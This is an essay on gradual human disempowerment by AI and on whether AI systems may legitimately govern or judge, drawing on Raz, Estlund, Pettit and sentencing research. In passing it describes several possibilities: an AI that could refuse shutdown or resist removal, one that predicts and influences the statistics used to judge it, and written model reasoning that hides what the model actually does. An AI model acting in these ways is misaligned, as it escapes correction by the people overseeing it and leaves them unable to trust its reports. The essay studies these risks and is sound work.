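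People might still live comfortably on shares or state benefits while the economy boomed, even as most of its output went into data centres and calculations that had nothing to do with them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until ordinary people struggle to afford necessities, even though the world is very rich.

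Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces, who had come prepared to break up the march, let them pass. An automated force would have had no officers to hesitate. Taxes give citizens influence more slowly, because a government that lives on them has to keep its citizens productive and reasonably cooperative. The rulers of some oil states can pay for the army and buy off the elite without asking the public for much. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a government living on taxes from AI companies would gradually become more like those states. AI might also write laws so complicated that citizens would need another AI to explain them.

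Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Beliefs and customs used to spread only from person to person, so those that ruined the people who held them tended to disappear with them. AI can now create ideas and pass them on by itself, which weakens that check. An early and fairly harmless example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting could then produce the same personality in other companies' models.

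Losses in one of these areas speed up losses in the others. A company that earns more by replacing staff with AI can use some of the money to lobby against limits and to run advertising that makes the change look normal. A state that taxes the company has less reason to resist the change, and citizens who get their news from AI may find it harder to organise.

Solving one problem can also create another. If wages disappear, the state could tax AI and pay everyone an income. This would keep people fed, but it would make them dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Similarly, a government that regulated what AI could tell people, in order to protect them from manipulation, would gain power over what they hear.

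### How sensible choices add up

Human interests can stop counting even if nobody wants them to. Suppose ten rival companies are each considering whether to replace their managers with AI. A company that does so gains 4 from lower costs, but it also slightly reduces people's control over the economy, which means a loss of 1 for the owners of each of the ten companies, including its own. Whatever the others do, each company is therefore 3 better off if it replaces its managers. But if all ten do so, each gains 4 and loses 10, leaving it 6 worse off than if none had. A company that held out while the other nine went ahead would do even worse, losing 9, so its directors could foresee this outcome and still vote to replace the managers.

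The real pressures may be stronger than in this example, because a company that falls behind can go bankrupt. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on human approval to lose to firms that don't, since AI can decide faster, work all night and copy itself for the cost of the computing. Countries that keep people in command of their armies may fear rivals that don't. If students avoid careers they think AI will take over, employers will run short of people and turn to AI sooner. Subramanyam Sahoo's 2026 extension of the argument adds that people who stop practising a job lose their skills, which makes it harder for them to object when AI takes more of it.

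Societies have escaped traps like this before. Nineteenth-century mill owners could say that they would go out of business if they alone stopped employing children, and Parliament solved the problem by applying the same law to all of them. Each of the ten companies would similarly gain from a law that stopped all ten. AI might make such agreements easier by helping to draft them and checking that everyone complied. If the AI does what people want, they can also ask it to warn them when they are losing influence and to advise them on how to keep it.

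This is the best answer to Kulveit and colleagues, and it works for a single country that acts early. It seems less likely to work between rival states, which have no parliament above them. It also becomes less likely to work over time, because people would need the state to rescue their place in the economy just as the state came to need them less. If an honest AI warned people, they would still have the same reason to ignore the warning, as the directors of the ten companies would. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI faithful to its maker's intentions is not enough.

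They start from the view that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, but not everyone would agree. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States from 1981 to 2002 and found that a majority that disagreed with the rich or with organised interests generally lost. This could mean that ordinary people have little influence left to lose. But it also fits the idea that ordinary people do well mainly when powerful groups need the same things. If so, they have more to fear from no longer being needed than they would if they firmly controlled their government.

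A more serious weakness is that the argument describes a mechanism without estimating how fast it works or how likely it is to run to completion. Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that would help, such as the share of economic output produced by AI, the fraction of major company decisions made by AI, and the complexity of new laws. Until someone has tracked these for several years, it will be hard to tell a society that is losing control from one that is merely delegating a lot of work.

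### What protected the aristocrats

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, has replied that people could lose power gradually and peacefully without becoming worse off. Europe's aristocrats lost their dominance to industry and commerce, but many of them still lived well, and almost everyone else became better off. Barnett expects something similar with AI, because the world is not zero-sum and AI systems could trade with people even if they had quite different aims. People would not need jobs, because they could live on land, businesses and investments, as retired people do. The law would protect them, just as it already protects each person from everyone else, who together could easily rob or kill that person.

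He also thinks AI systems may deserve moral consideration themselves, in which case a gain for them would matter morally. But someone who doubts this could still accept the rest of the argument, which is about whether people would be safe.

The aristocrats who did well had several advantages. They owned land that the new industries wanted for mines, railways and housing. In Britain they kept a chamber of Parliament, which could block most legislation until 1911. The industrialists who overtook them were people like them, who bought country houses and sometimes married into aristocratic families. Above all, the industrialists also owned property and relied on the same courts to protect it. Where a new regime rejected private property, as in Russia after 1917, aristocrats lost their estates and many lost their lives.

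Barnett could fairly say this supports him, since AI-run businesses would also need contracts and courts. But a group can uphold the law among its own members and deny it to outsiders. American settlers scrupulously enforced one another's land titles while they broke treaties with the peoples whose land it had been. For the law to protect humans, AI systems would have to want it to cover people as well as AI.

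Retired people are an even less reassuring comparison. They are safe partly because they vote and partly because everyone who is still working hopes to be old one day. AIs would not have that second reason to protect humans, since no AI expects to become human.

Investments would keep people comfortable only if their money kept up with the price of what they need. In one hypothetical case, people start with 90% of all wealth, and companies with no human owner have the other 10%. Both earn 10% a year, but people spend half of what they earn, while the companies reinvest everything. After a century, people are about 130 times as rich as they were but own only 8% of the total. They could buy far more of anything that AI makes abundant, such as medicine or entertainment. But if the price of land had risen in step with total wealth, to about 1,500 times what it was, their money would buy less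 than a tenth of the land it once did.

A law requiring every company to have human owners would prevent this, and a tax on wealth that no person owns might too. Both depend on people keeping control of the law, so Barnett's argument relies on control that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. He may be right that people could safely give up most of their economic role, but only if they keep their political power as they do so.

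Norway's experience suggests that this is possible. It was already a stable democracy when it found a major oil field in 1969, and it has remained one. It put most of the oil money into a fund, spends only a small part of the fund each year, and still pays for most of its budget with ordinary taxes, so its government still needs working citizens. Norway had its institutions in place before the money came, and it had no rival that would have overtaken it if it was careful.

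If the danger is that institutions will stop needing people, some handovers matter far more than others. Letting an AI perform a hospital's gallbladder operations hardly changes what the government needs from its citizens. But replacing the officers in a police force or an army removes people who might refuse an order, and the chance that they would refuse protects even citizens who never meet them.

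## Whether better decisions give a right to decide

People can't refuse an official's decision the way a patient who distrusts a hospital's AI can refuse an operation. In a dry farming valley, a water minister might decide each summer how much each farm and town may draw from the river. A farmer who pumps more than her share pays a fine, whether or not she agrees with his figures. Suppose an AI could divide the water so that far fewer orchards died and no town ran short, while giving people's interests proper weight, and that the valley could still remove it. The minister would be foolish to ignore its advice. But if he gives it his office, the farmer will have to obey it, and its better judgement may not be enough to give her that duty.

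### The case for the best judge

Some philosophers think better judgement is enough to give someone a right to decide. Richard Arneson defends an instrumental view of authority, on which people should choose a form of government only for its results. A vote gives a person a small amount of power over others, and he thinks nobody has a right to such power unless their having it makes things go better overall. Arneson supports democracy because he thinks it tends to produce better results than the alternatives. By the same reasoning, people should prefer rule by an AI if it produced better results still.

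Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), compares voters to a jury. If jurors ignored the evidence and convicted a man, he could fairly object that they had no right to decide his fate. Brennan thinks citizens have the same complaint against an electorate that chooses a government in ignorance. He argues for considering epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, which might give extra votes to people who pass a test. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes a superintelligent ruler as the logical extreme of this argument.

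David Estlund, who opposes epistocracy, set out the reasoning for it so that he could find the mistake. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, restates it roughly as follows:

1. Some political decisions are better than others by a standard that doesn't depend on who made them or how.
2. In any society, some people can recognise the better decisions more reliably than the rest.
3. Political procedures are more likely to be legitimate if those people have most or all of the power to decide.
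4. So political procedures are more likely to be legitimate if an elite of this kind holds authority.

Critics have usually attacked the second step. As Rost notes, the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that rulers would need more knowledge and virtue than any identifiable group has ever shown. A superintelligence might have the knowledge, so anyone who opposed epistocracy only because human experts know too little would need another objection.

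An instrumentalist need not favour the AI, however, because a form of government also affects the people who live under it. In 1861 John Stuart Mill imagined a good despot of "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". He thought that people with no part in public decisions would lose the ability to make them and much of their concern for one another. If he was right, the valley might have healthier orchards for thirty years but end up with worse citizens. Arneson could count that decline as a bad result. But an AI minister that left the valley's other decisions to its people might do little harm of this kind, so on Arneson's view the AI could still have the better claim to this one office.

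### Raz's test

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how it could be justified to subject one's will to someone else's. He gives a more precise answer, the normal justification thesis, which holds that an authority is legitimate when people would conform better to the reasons that already apply to them by trying to follow its directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly.

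The farmer has reasons to keep her trees alive and to leave enough water for the town downstream. She doesn't know how much forty other farms will pump, so she can follow her reasons better by accepting the ministry's figure than by deciding alone. On Raz's account, the figure then replaces her judgement instead of being one more consideration for her to weigh. If she worked out her own share each morning, she would lose the benefit of the ministry's figure.

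This thesis could easily justify rule by an AI, since it doesn't require a ruler to be human or elected. Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception* that Raz also gave consent a very small role, because it can justify an authority only when that authority already almost qualifies. Raz did let authority vary from person to person, so an expert pharmacologist might not have to obey the government about the safety of drugs. But a superintelligence would know more than the pharmacologist too, so it could also have authority over her.

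Raz set two further conditions. The first, the dependence thesis, is that an authority must base its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to its subjects. An indifferent AI would fail this condition even if it happened to set good shares, because it would have set them without weighing the farmer's reasons.

The second, the independence condition, is that acting for the right reasons must be more important in the matter than deciding for oneself. An AI might pick a better husband for the farmer than she would, and a career that made her happier than growing almonds. It still couldn't have authority over either choice, because people partly create their own lives by making such choices, and Raz thought this valuable even when they choose badly.

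The condition protects the farmer's marriage but may not protect the minister's office, since the farmer never decided her neighbours' water shares for herself. In a democracy, other voters can outvote her, and she must still obey. To keep the AI out of government, someone would have to argue that communities, too, have matters they should settle for themselves, even at some loss of accuracy. That seems right about whether the valley should go on farming, but much less so about how fast a reservoir evaporates. Raz's account gives limited help in extending the condition to communities. In *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, Rondel (2012) argues that the soundness of democratic decisions can't fully explain why they bind people.

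Another possible obstacle is Raz's claim, quoted by Kirby, that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects", though Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work imply the opposite. If legitimacy must be knowable, the farmer needs some way to check the AI's record. She could compare the valley's harvests with those in the next valley, which still has a human minister. Rost expects such checks to fail for an AI that governed a whole country, because it would change conditions so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. It could also predict and influence the statistics that people used to judge it. If legitimacy need not be knowable, an AI could have authority over a farmer who has no good grounds to believe that it does. Kirby argues that the farmer would then no longer be relying on her own judgement when she obeyed, although Raz claimed that authority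 leaves this self-reliance intact.

### Experts and bosses

Estlund replies to the would-be expert ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A nutritionist may know what her neighbour should eat, but she has no right to order him to stop eating cake. Estlund therefore rejects the third step of the argument for epistocracy, the claim that superior knowledge gives someone a right to rule.

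He requires a government's justification to be acceptable to every qualified point of view, though not everyone must actually agree to the government. A view that gives no weight to some people's interests because of their race, for example, would not qualify, so a racist's objection couldn't block a just law. But a reasonable person could object to extra votes for graduates. Even if graduates know more, they may share biases that nobody has identified yet, and those biases could do more harm than their knowledge does good.

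That objection also applies to an AI. A developer chose its training, which may have given it a slight preference for towns over farms that no test has revealed. People in the valley can count the orchards that die, but they have no neutral way to determine how many dying orchards would justify filling the town's swimming pool. A reasonable farmer could therefore doubt the AI on the point that matters most to her.

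An AI minister doesn't rank some citizens above others, however, so part of the complaint about graduates disappears. Donahue, in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, concludes that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to AI rule. He objects instead that a people under such rule would have too little chance to build up a record of moral achievement together. Societies abolished slavery after long argument, and they couldn't have taken the same credit if a machine had ordered it. This loss resembles the surgeon's when she stops operating, and the objection has the same limit, since voters can't ask the enslaved to wait for the sake of the voters' own achievements. Donahue's objection is more persuasive where delay would do little harm, or where people would probably reach a good decision by themselves.

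Estlund's own theory also leaves room for some rule by experts. He describes a flight attendant who takes charge after a crash and tells a passenger to help the injured. The passenger never agreed to obey her, but he would be wrong to refuse, and Estlund thinks this is enough to give her authority over him. If the valley flooded and only an AI could direct the evacuation, the AI might gain authority in the same way, though presumably only until the water went down.

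How far Estlund's theory protects human government depends on who counts as qualified. If an AI's superior judgement ever became as obvious as a calculator's superiority at long division, people who doubted it might no longer count as qualified, and his requirement would then no longer rule out government by AI. At present, people have plenty of reasonable grounds for doubting that AI has better judgement.

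### Reasons that people can follow

Even a government's good decisions may lack legitimacy if nobody can understand how it reaches them. Danaher fears a gradual slide into what he calls algocracy, in which algorithms structure and limit what people in a system can do. His example is an Amazon warehouse. A human storekeeper would keep the books together, but Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is space. This is more efficient, and the workers know its purpose, but they can't find anything unless the software directs them. Danaher expects something similar to happen to government if officials adopt systems they roughly understand and then connect and improve them until nobody can follow the result. He thinks this would threaten legitimacy because a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it.

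Danaher would not be satisfied if the farmer knew only that the AI aimed to save orchards. She needn't read every line of code, but she must be able to examine and challenge the factors that determined her share. This may be hard to arrange, because the company may treat the method as a trade secret and the AI will have learned its rules from data rather than from a programmer who could explain them. Danaher still doesn't recommend abolishing such systems, which can catch tax evaders that an understaffed office would miss and might treat minorities more fairly than prejudiced officials do. He doubts that any single remedy, such as human review, could preserve both these benefits and people's understanding of the decisions.

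Automatic rule might escape this objection if only people owe one another explanations. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity makes rule illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of what rulers owe the public, and an algorithm may not owe the public anything in the relevant sense. This is a fair criticism of Danaher's argument, but it doesn't help the minister much. He owes the farmer an explanation for her fine, and he can't remove that duty by handing the decision to an algorithm that owes her nothing.

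In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) separates three questions about a use of power: whether it is justified in substance, whether it follows a legitimate procedure, and whether the right people are exercising it. Showing the farmer that her share is correct answers only the first question. To judge the other two, she needs to know how the AI reached the figure and who set its goal.

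More research may help with some of this. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see, which better interpretability tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human mind could follow even with full access. A superintelligence limited to reasons people could follow might lose much of what made it better. The valley's people would then have to choose between a good minister they understood and a better one whose reasoning they couldn't follow. Most people would probably choose the better one to deal with a reservoir's evaporation, but a farmer about to lose her land would have good reason to insist on an explanation.

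### Whether anyone stands above anyone

Thomas Christiano bases his case for democracy on equality. People disagree about justice, and everyone's judgement tends to favour their own interests and background. If one group decides for all, the others can see that their interests and judgement count for less. Equal votes let each person see that the government treats them as an equal. Under an AI minister, no citizen would have a bigger say than any other. But Christiano doesn't think people achieve equality by making everyone worse off, and the valley could give everyone an equal say instead. Rost adds that even if a superintelligence were treating people as equals, they might be unable to tell.

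Niko Kolodny's version depends more directly on who the ruler is. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that much of political thought comes from a concern to avoid relations of inferiority, in which one person stands above another. Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that in this theory only natural persons can stand in such relations. Kolodny thinks it makes no sense to rank a person below a state or a company. In his view, the threat to equality is the power of officials, since the state "is, when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people".

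An AI minister might therefore be an improvement. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that people who care about equality should welcome automated systems that apply the law, because a machine isn't anyone's social superior. They note that Kolodny has written favourably of laws inherited from the dead for much the same reason. But in *Dehumanising Borders*, Branford objects on egalitarian grounds to using AI to make border controls fairer.

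Whether Sparks and Jayaram's argument works for the valley depends on who controls the AI. Kolodny counts two people's formal influence as equal if their votes would have the same chance of deciding the result, assuming every pattern of other votes is equally likely. Suppose five households settle the water shares by majority vote. For any one household, the other four can vote in sixteen ways and split evenly in six, so each household has a 6 in 16 chance of casting the deciding vote. If the AI sets the shares without taking instructions from anyone, each household's chance of deciding the result is 0, so their influence is still equal. But if one household owns the AI and can rewrite its instructions, that household's chance is 1 and the others' is 0.

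Real AI systems have owners, and somebody can usually rewrite their instructions. The valley might believe it had replaced a minister with a neutral machine when it had given the office to a company. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that private firms already set rules about speech and access for huge numbers of people, without going through institutions whose authority the public recognises. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, holds that the more an institution matters in people's lives, the more important it is that authority over it comes from them. By that standard, a company that can decide which farms get water needs far more public authority than one that sells the valley accounting software.

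Sparks and Jayaram accept that a system can carry out its owners' will, as when a bank's lending program encodes the bankers' interests and customers can't contest it. To reduce domination, they think, a system should be adopted by the public's representatives, use only factors that everyone could accept as relevant, and let people contest its decisions. Even a system that failed these tests might improve on an official who could do as he liked, since people would know the rules in advance and wouldn't have to flatter him.

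Kolodny's reassurance about machines also depends on AI not being a person. A future AI with a mind and moral standing like a person's could be a farmer's social superior. So the more someone believes that AI systems deserve to be treated as equals, the more reason they have, on Kolodny's account, to object to an AI ruler.

### A kind master

In Philip Pettit's republican theory, a person is free only if no one has an unchecked power to interfere in her important choices, even a power that is never used. An employer who could sack his staff for criticising the government may choose to let them do it. They still speak only with his permission, so Pettit says that he dominates them, however tolerant he is, just as a kind master dominates a slave.

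Pettit, unlike Kolodny, doesn't require the master to be human. He defines an agent as a system that can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its picture of its surroundings. A local council fits this definition, and so would an AI that managed a river. The dominating agent must also know that it has the power to interfere. A traffic camera doesn't know this, which is consistent with Sparks and Jayaram's claim that automated systems can't dominate anyone because they have no will. They made an exception for highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, which they called remote from their concerns, but it is much less remote now that AI agents pursue goals for hours without supervision.

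Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence. He begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that people might survive as the machines' pets if they were lucky. Researchers have mostly responded by trying to make AI friendly. Sparrow thinks this misses the problem, because "the pets of kind owners are still pets". A friendly AI might consult people before acting and do exactly what they asked, but if it could ignore them whenever it liked, they would be free only because it chose to let them be.

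Engineers might try to build an AI that could never want to harm people. Sparrow allows that this strains the theory, but thinks people would still be unfree if the AI's wishes could change and it could then harm them. They would be free only if it were incapable of wanting to harm them. He doubts anyone could impose that limit on a superintelligence, and adds that permanently fixed aims would be dangerous if its idea of people's interests differed from their own.

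By a standard this strict, people may never have been free. Simpson argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that citizens need enough power to resist their government, and that a people with that much power could also dominate any one of its members. Pettit replies that a crowd that might someday unite against someone isn't yet an agent with power over her. It becomes one when its members know that they would back one another up, like the hostile customers of a café who all know that the others would help drive a stranger out. By the same reasoning, an AI that someone may build in 2040 doesn't dominate anyone today.

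This reply doesn't apply to an existing superintelligence that accepts being switched off but could refuse. An army in a stable democracy is in a similar position, since its generals could overthrow the government but don't. Pettit allows that social norms and the fear of disgrace can sometimes restrain the powerful well enough without a law. But a general who plans a coup has to worry that his soldiers will refuse to follow him. If only the AI's good character restrains it, people depend on that character just as a slave depends on a kind master's.

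Pettit's objection can be answered in practice in the valley. The AI's power isn't unchecked if the farmers can contest its figures and the council can remove it without its cooperation. The danger may come from other systems. Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that the algorithms behind social media and online advertising already threaten republican freedom, although they are far from superintelligent.

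Someone could accept all this and still prefer living under a kind master to being free and hungry. Pettit's theory identifies what people would lose under a benevolent superintelligence, but it doesn't show that they should refuse every cure or comfort to avoid that loss. People in the valley can get most of the benefit while keeping control, so they have little reason to accept a master.

### Giving away other people's say

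Perhaps the AI could get its authority from the people who want it to rule. Mill discussed a version of this in *On Liberty* (1859) when he asked whether someone may sell himself into slavery. He generally opposed interfering with people's voluntary choices, because he respected their liberty and thought them the best judges of what they could live with. But a man who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty in a single act, and Mill wrote that "it is not freedom" to be allowed to do this. Respect for the man's liberty is therefore no reason to enforce the sale.

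Mill's argument doesn't rule out every grant of power. A man who takes a job also agrees to follow orders, but he can resign. Mill also said there should be some freedom to withdraw from nearly every agreement that isn't about money. If the valley appoints an AI for four years and can dismiss it sooner, its people haven't sold themselves. If they appoint it for ever, or can't dismiss it because they have forgotten how to manage the river, they come much closer to doing so.

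The slave in Mill's example gives away only his own freedom, but if 60% of the valley votes to make the AI its permanent minister, they also give away the say of the other 40%. People who lose a vote must normally accept the result, but they can try to win the next one, and this vote would take that chance away. A majority has the right to decide partly because everyone has an equal say, so it can't easily use that right to end everyone's say. Germany's constitution applies this principle by forbidding even amendments that would abolish democracy.

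Estlund (2019) asks in *Epistocratic Paternalism* whether democracy is required even if voters would decide against it. Anyone who answers yes has to overrule a majority in the name of democracy. That is uncomfortable, but the majority loses less than it seems. If the law lets the 60% appoint the AI only for a term, they can still have the minister they want and reappoint it when the term ends. They lose only the power to stop themselves and others from changing their minds.

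People not yet born can't vote on the arrangement. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive when a law passed would be dead within about nineteen years, and concluded that every law should expire by then. Madison replied that later generations also benefit from what earlier ones build, and that they can show they accept a law by leaving it in place.

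Madison's reply is convincing about ordinary laws, which the living can repeal. It doesn't work for an AI that nobody can remove, because its staying in place wouldn't be evidence that people accept it. Kolodny's point about inherited laws doesn't help much either. The dead can't resist when someone amends their laws, but an AI minister might, and it would also go on making new decisions.

Ancient Rome tried to limit such grants of power in advance. In an emergency it could appoint a dictator for up to six months to preserve the constitution rather than change it. Rost recalls that Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, ended the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. He lived among people who expected him to step down and could make him regret staying. When Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, he had an army, and the Senate voted him the title.

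## What human judges and officials add

Even if a government appoints an AI lawfully and for a limited term, it still has to ask whether the AI can do the whole job. A judge passing sentence must choose a fitting punishment, but she must also listen to the offender, give reasons he can challenge and consider mercy. She must answer for her mistakes, and there must be a way to remove her.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) describes a hypothetical case that calls for a judge's discretion. John Smith, who is 25 and has been out of work for a year, robs a bank and waves a gun at the teller to hurry her. He doesn't know that she is ill, and she dies of a heart attack. He pleads guilty to manslaughter and asks for a light sentence because he never meant to kill anyone. The judge can sentence him to between five and fifteen years and must consider the crime, his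 character and record, and the stress he was under, but the law doesn't fix how much each should count.

### Choosing a judge by the opinions

The American law professor Eugene Volokh thinks people should assess an AI judge by what it writes. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he proposes a contest in which human judges and an AI write opinions on the same cases, and a panel compares them. If the AI regularly wins, and engineers can protect it against hacking, he thinks society should in principle accept it as a judge, even though its opinions involve no human judgement. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) quotes him as saying it would then be hard to see why anyone should prefer judges "proven to produce a worse work product".

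This is close to how people already treat human judges. An appeal court can't observe a judge's thinking, so it reads her reasons and checks whether they are sound.

But a persuasive opinion can reach the wrong result. A language model can write a convincing case for giving Smith five years and another for giving him fifteen, both within a minute. When a careful opinion took a judge several days to write, its quality was some evidence that she had thought hard about the case. It is much weaker evidence when a polished argument can be produced so quickly. Volokh's panel could ask the AI to argue for both sentences and then choose the better argument, but then the panel would be deciding Smith's sentence itself.

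In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) makes a bolder case to textualists, who hold that judges should apply the words of a statute as written. He imagines a country founded in 2030 in which elected people write the laws and a state language model, Judge.AI, applies them. People can find out in advance how it would rule. He argues that anyone who dislikes this arrangement isn't really a textualist.

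Advance rulings on what a law means would help, because American federal courts refuse to give them and a company may learn the meaning only after someone sues. But if a statute sets a sentence of five to fifteen years, even a perfect reader of it could report only that range. Someone would still have to choose a sentence within it, without guidance from the text.

### The courts people have now

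Volokh argues that AI judges need only be as fair as human ones, and that is a low standard. In a 1974 study, fifty federal judges in and around New York sentenced defendants in the same written cases. One judge gave an extortionist twenty years and a $65,000 fine, while another gave him three years and no fine. A 2007 study of American asylum decisions found a judge in Miami who accepted 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building who accepted 88%.

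The United States Sentencing Commission found that from 2017 to 2021 Black men received federal sentences 13.4% longer than white men's, after it adjusted for factors such as criminal history. Among men who went to prison the gap was 4.7%, which suggests that much of the overall gap came from differences in who received probation. Unrecorded differences between cases may explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain enough to remove the concern. Courts are also slow. At the end of September 2025, nearly 80,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales.

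An AI would certainly be faster and probably more consistent, but it might not be less biased. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* points out that language models trained on past judgments inherit the courts' biases and sometimes amplify them. A model that imitated American sentencing perfectly would reproduce its 13.4% racial gap. But researchers could test the model for racial bias by giving it ten thousand case files and changing only the defendant's race, which they can't do with a judge.

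The most impressive evidence for algorithms comes from bail decisions. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that in New York City an algorithm could have cut crime by released defendants by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 42% without more crime. But bail depends on predicting whether a defendant will flee or reoffend, which can be checked later for those released, while no later event can show whether someone deserved a nine-year sentence.

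Consistency can also make mistakes harder to notice. When two judges treat similar robbers differently, an appeal court can see the disagreement and ask which of them is right. If one AI sentences everybody, it may make the same mistake in every courtroom, with no conflicting decisions to reveal it.

### Listening to the defendant

Fairer results would not answer the objection that Smith needs to be heard. Chen and colleagues cite the legal theorist Lon Fuller, who thought courts are distinctive because the people affected take part by presenting evidence and reasoned argument. They also cite Jeremy Waldron, who says legal procedure treats people "as though they had a view or perspective of their own".

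On Fuller's view, a machine that can't respond to reasons can't hold a hearing. That was a strong objection to programs that turned a few facts into a score. A current language model can follow Smith's argument, ask him about a gap in it, and change the proposed sentence in response. It can do so in his first language, at any hour, and for as long as he likes. A tired judge who wrote the sentence before the hearing would be holding a hearing only in form.

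If Smith apologises, he may still want a person to accept that he means it. The teller's family may want someone capable of grief to understand what he took from them. For them, part of the purpose of a hearing is to speak to another member of their society, and an AI could provide only the form of that.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia surveyed ordinary Americans, who read about Smith's sentence, a refusal of bail or a dispute over a damaged camera. The man in the story always lost. A human or an algorithm made the decision, with or without a hearing, and the reasoning was either easy to follow or too complex to describe simply. The stories presented both kinds of judge as highly competent.

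People rated proceedings as fairer with a human judge than with an algorithm. But a hearing raised the ratings of both, so people didn't regard talking to the algorithm as meaningless. The algorithm could be rated as equally fair when it offered a hearing or clear reasoning that the human judge did not. That comparison is uneven, but it is realistic if human courts are too busy to hear everybody.

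The researchers also explored why the gap existed, and found that beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of it than beliefs about whether the judge had understood the man or let him have his say. If that is right, good evidence of an AI's accuracy might shrink the gap further. But the participants were only reading about someone else's case, and a man facing fifteen years may care more than they did about who listens to him.

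Newer experiments had similar results. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found that participants rated AI judges as less fair than human judges, both in their procedure and in how they treated people. Participants rated a human and an AI working together about the same as a human alone. These studies measure attitudes to decisions labelled as human or AI, not how well a current model conducts a hearing.

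### Giving reasons that can be contested

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested explanations on 4,250 people in Germany. Participants read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother looking for a daycare place and a student applying for a master's course. Some saw only the decision. Others also saw the general rule, an account of how the rule applied to that person, or an empty reference to the applicable regulations.

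Individual explanations made decisions seem fairer. The effect was larger for automated decisions than for human ones, and in some cases it effectively closed the gap in perceived fairness between them. An overworked official may send a million applicants the same paragraph, but an AI can write an individual explanation for each one.

The reasons given for Smith's sentence should make it feel fair, but they should also help his lawyer find any mistake, which they can do only if they are the real reasons. Google's accidental training run showed that a model's written reasoning can omit what the model is actually doing. Human judges also invent respectable reasons after the fact, and an appeal court can't rerun a judge to check them.

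An appeal court could run an AI judge again on the same case. A defendant's lawyer could change only his address, and if the sentence fell by a year, she would have an excellent ground of appeal. An AI judge could therefore be easier to contest than a human one, provided that defendants have access to the system. Defendants have not always had that access. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a sentence after the judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker kept its method secret. The court allowed such scores if they came with written warnings, but said they must not determine the sentence.

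### Mercy

A court can write some kinds of mercy into its rules, such as a year off a sentence for remorse, and an AI can apply these as reliably as any other rule. But sometimes a judge sees that the rules give a result nobody should want. In *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, the lawyer Ehrlich (2026) argues that conscience lies in the power to refuse such a result, even when it is mechanically correct.

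Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had already considered in an earlier experiment. Researchers had varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o followed precedent however sympathetic the defendant seemed, even when Posner and Saran prompted it to behave more like the judges. A newer model may be easier to persuade to show mercy, but somebody would then have to decide how merciful it should be.

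It isn't obviously a fault that sympathy doesn't affect GPT-4o's decisions. Judges may feel the most sympathy for defendants who remind them of their own sons, and if so, mercy contributes to the racial gap in sentencing. Smith might do better with a judge who felt for him, but a surly defendant with the same record might prefer GPT-4o.

In other cases, judges have shown mercy for a reason most people would defend. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia courts that gave judges a score for each offender's risk of committing another crime. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges tended to be lenient with them because of their age. This was an error by the tool's standard, but the judges were pursuing another aim of sentencing, one that an AI trained only to prevent crime would have no reason to consider.

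Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson object, more basically, that in a democracy those who judge should be liable to be judged in turn. An AI can't go to prison, so it can't imagine the sentence as something that might happen to it. This is a good argument for juries but a weaker one for professional judges, few of whom were ever likely to commit a crime because they couldn't pay the rent.

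### Answering for mistakes and being removable

If the judge gives Smith fifteen years because she misread his record, a higher court can correct her and newspapers can name her. Smith usually can't sue her, since most legal systems protect judges from claims over their rulings. So she is accountable largely because she has to explain herself in public and cares what people think.

An AI can explain its decisions too, and engineers may be able to correct its mistake in every court at once, which reprimanding a judge could not do. But punishing or shaming an AI would be pointless, so people still have to answer for the system. The court may blame the company that built it, the company may blame the ministry that chose its settings, and the ministry may point out that the court approved them. Before courts use the AI, the law would have to name one person who must explain its errors and has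 the power to correct them.

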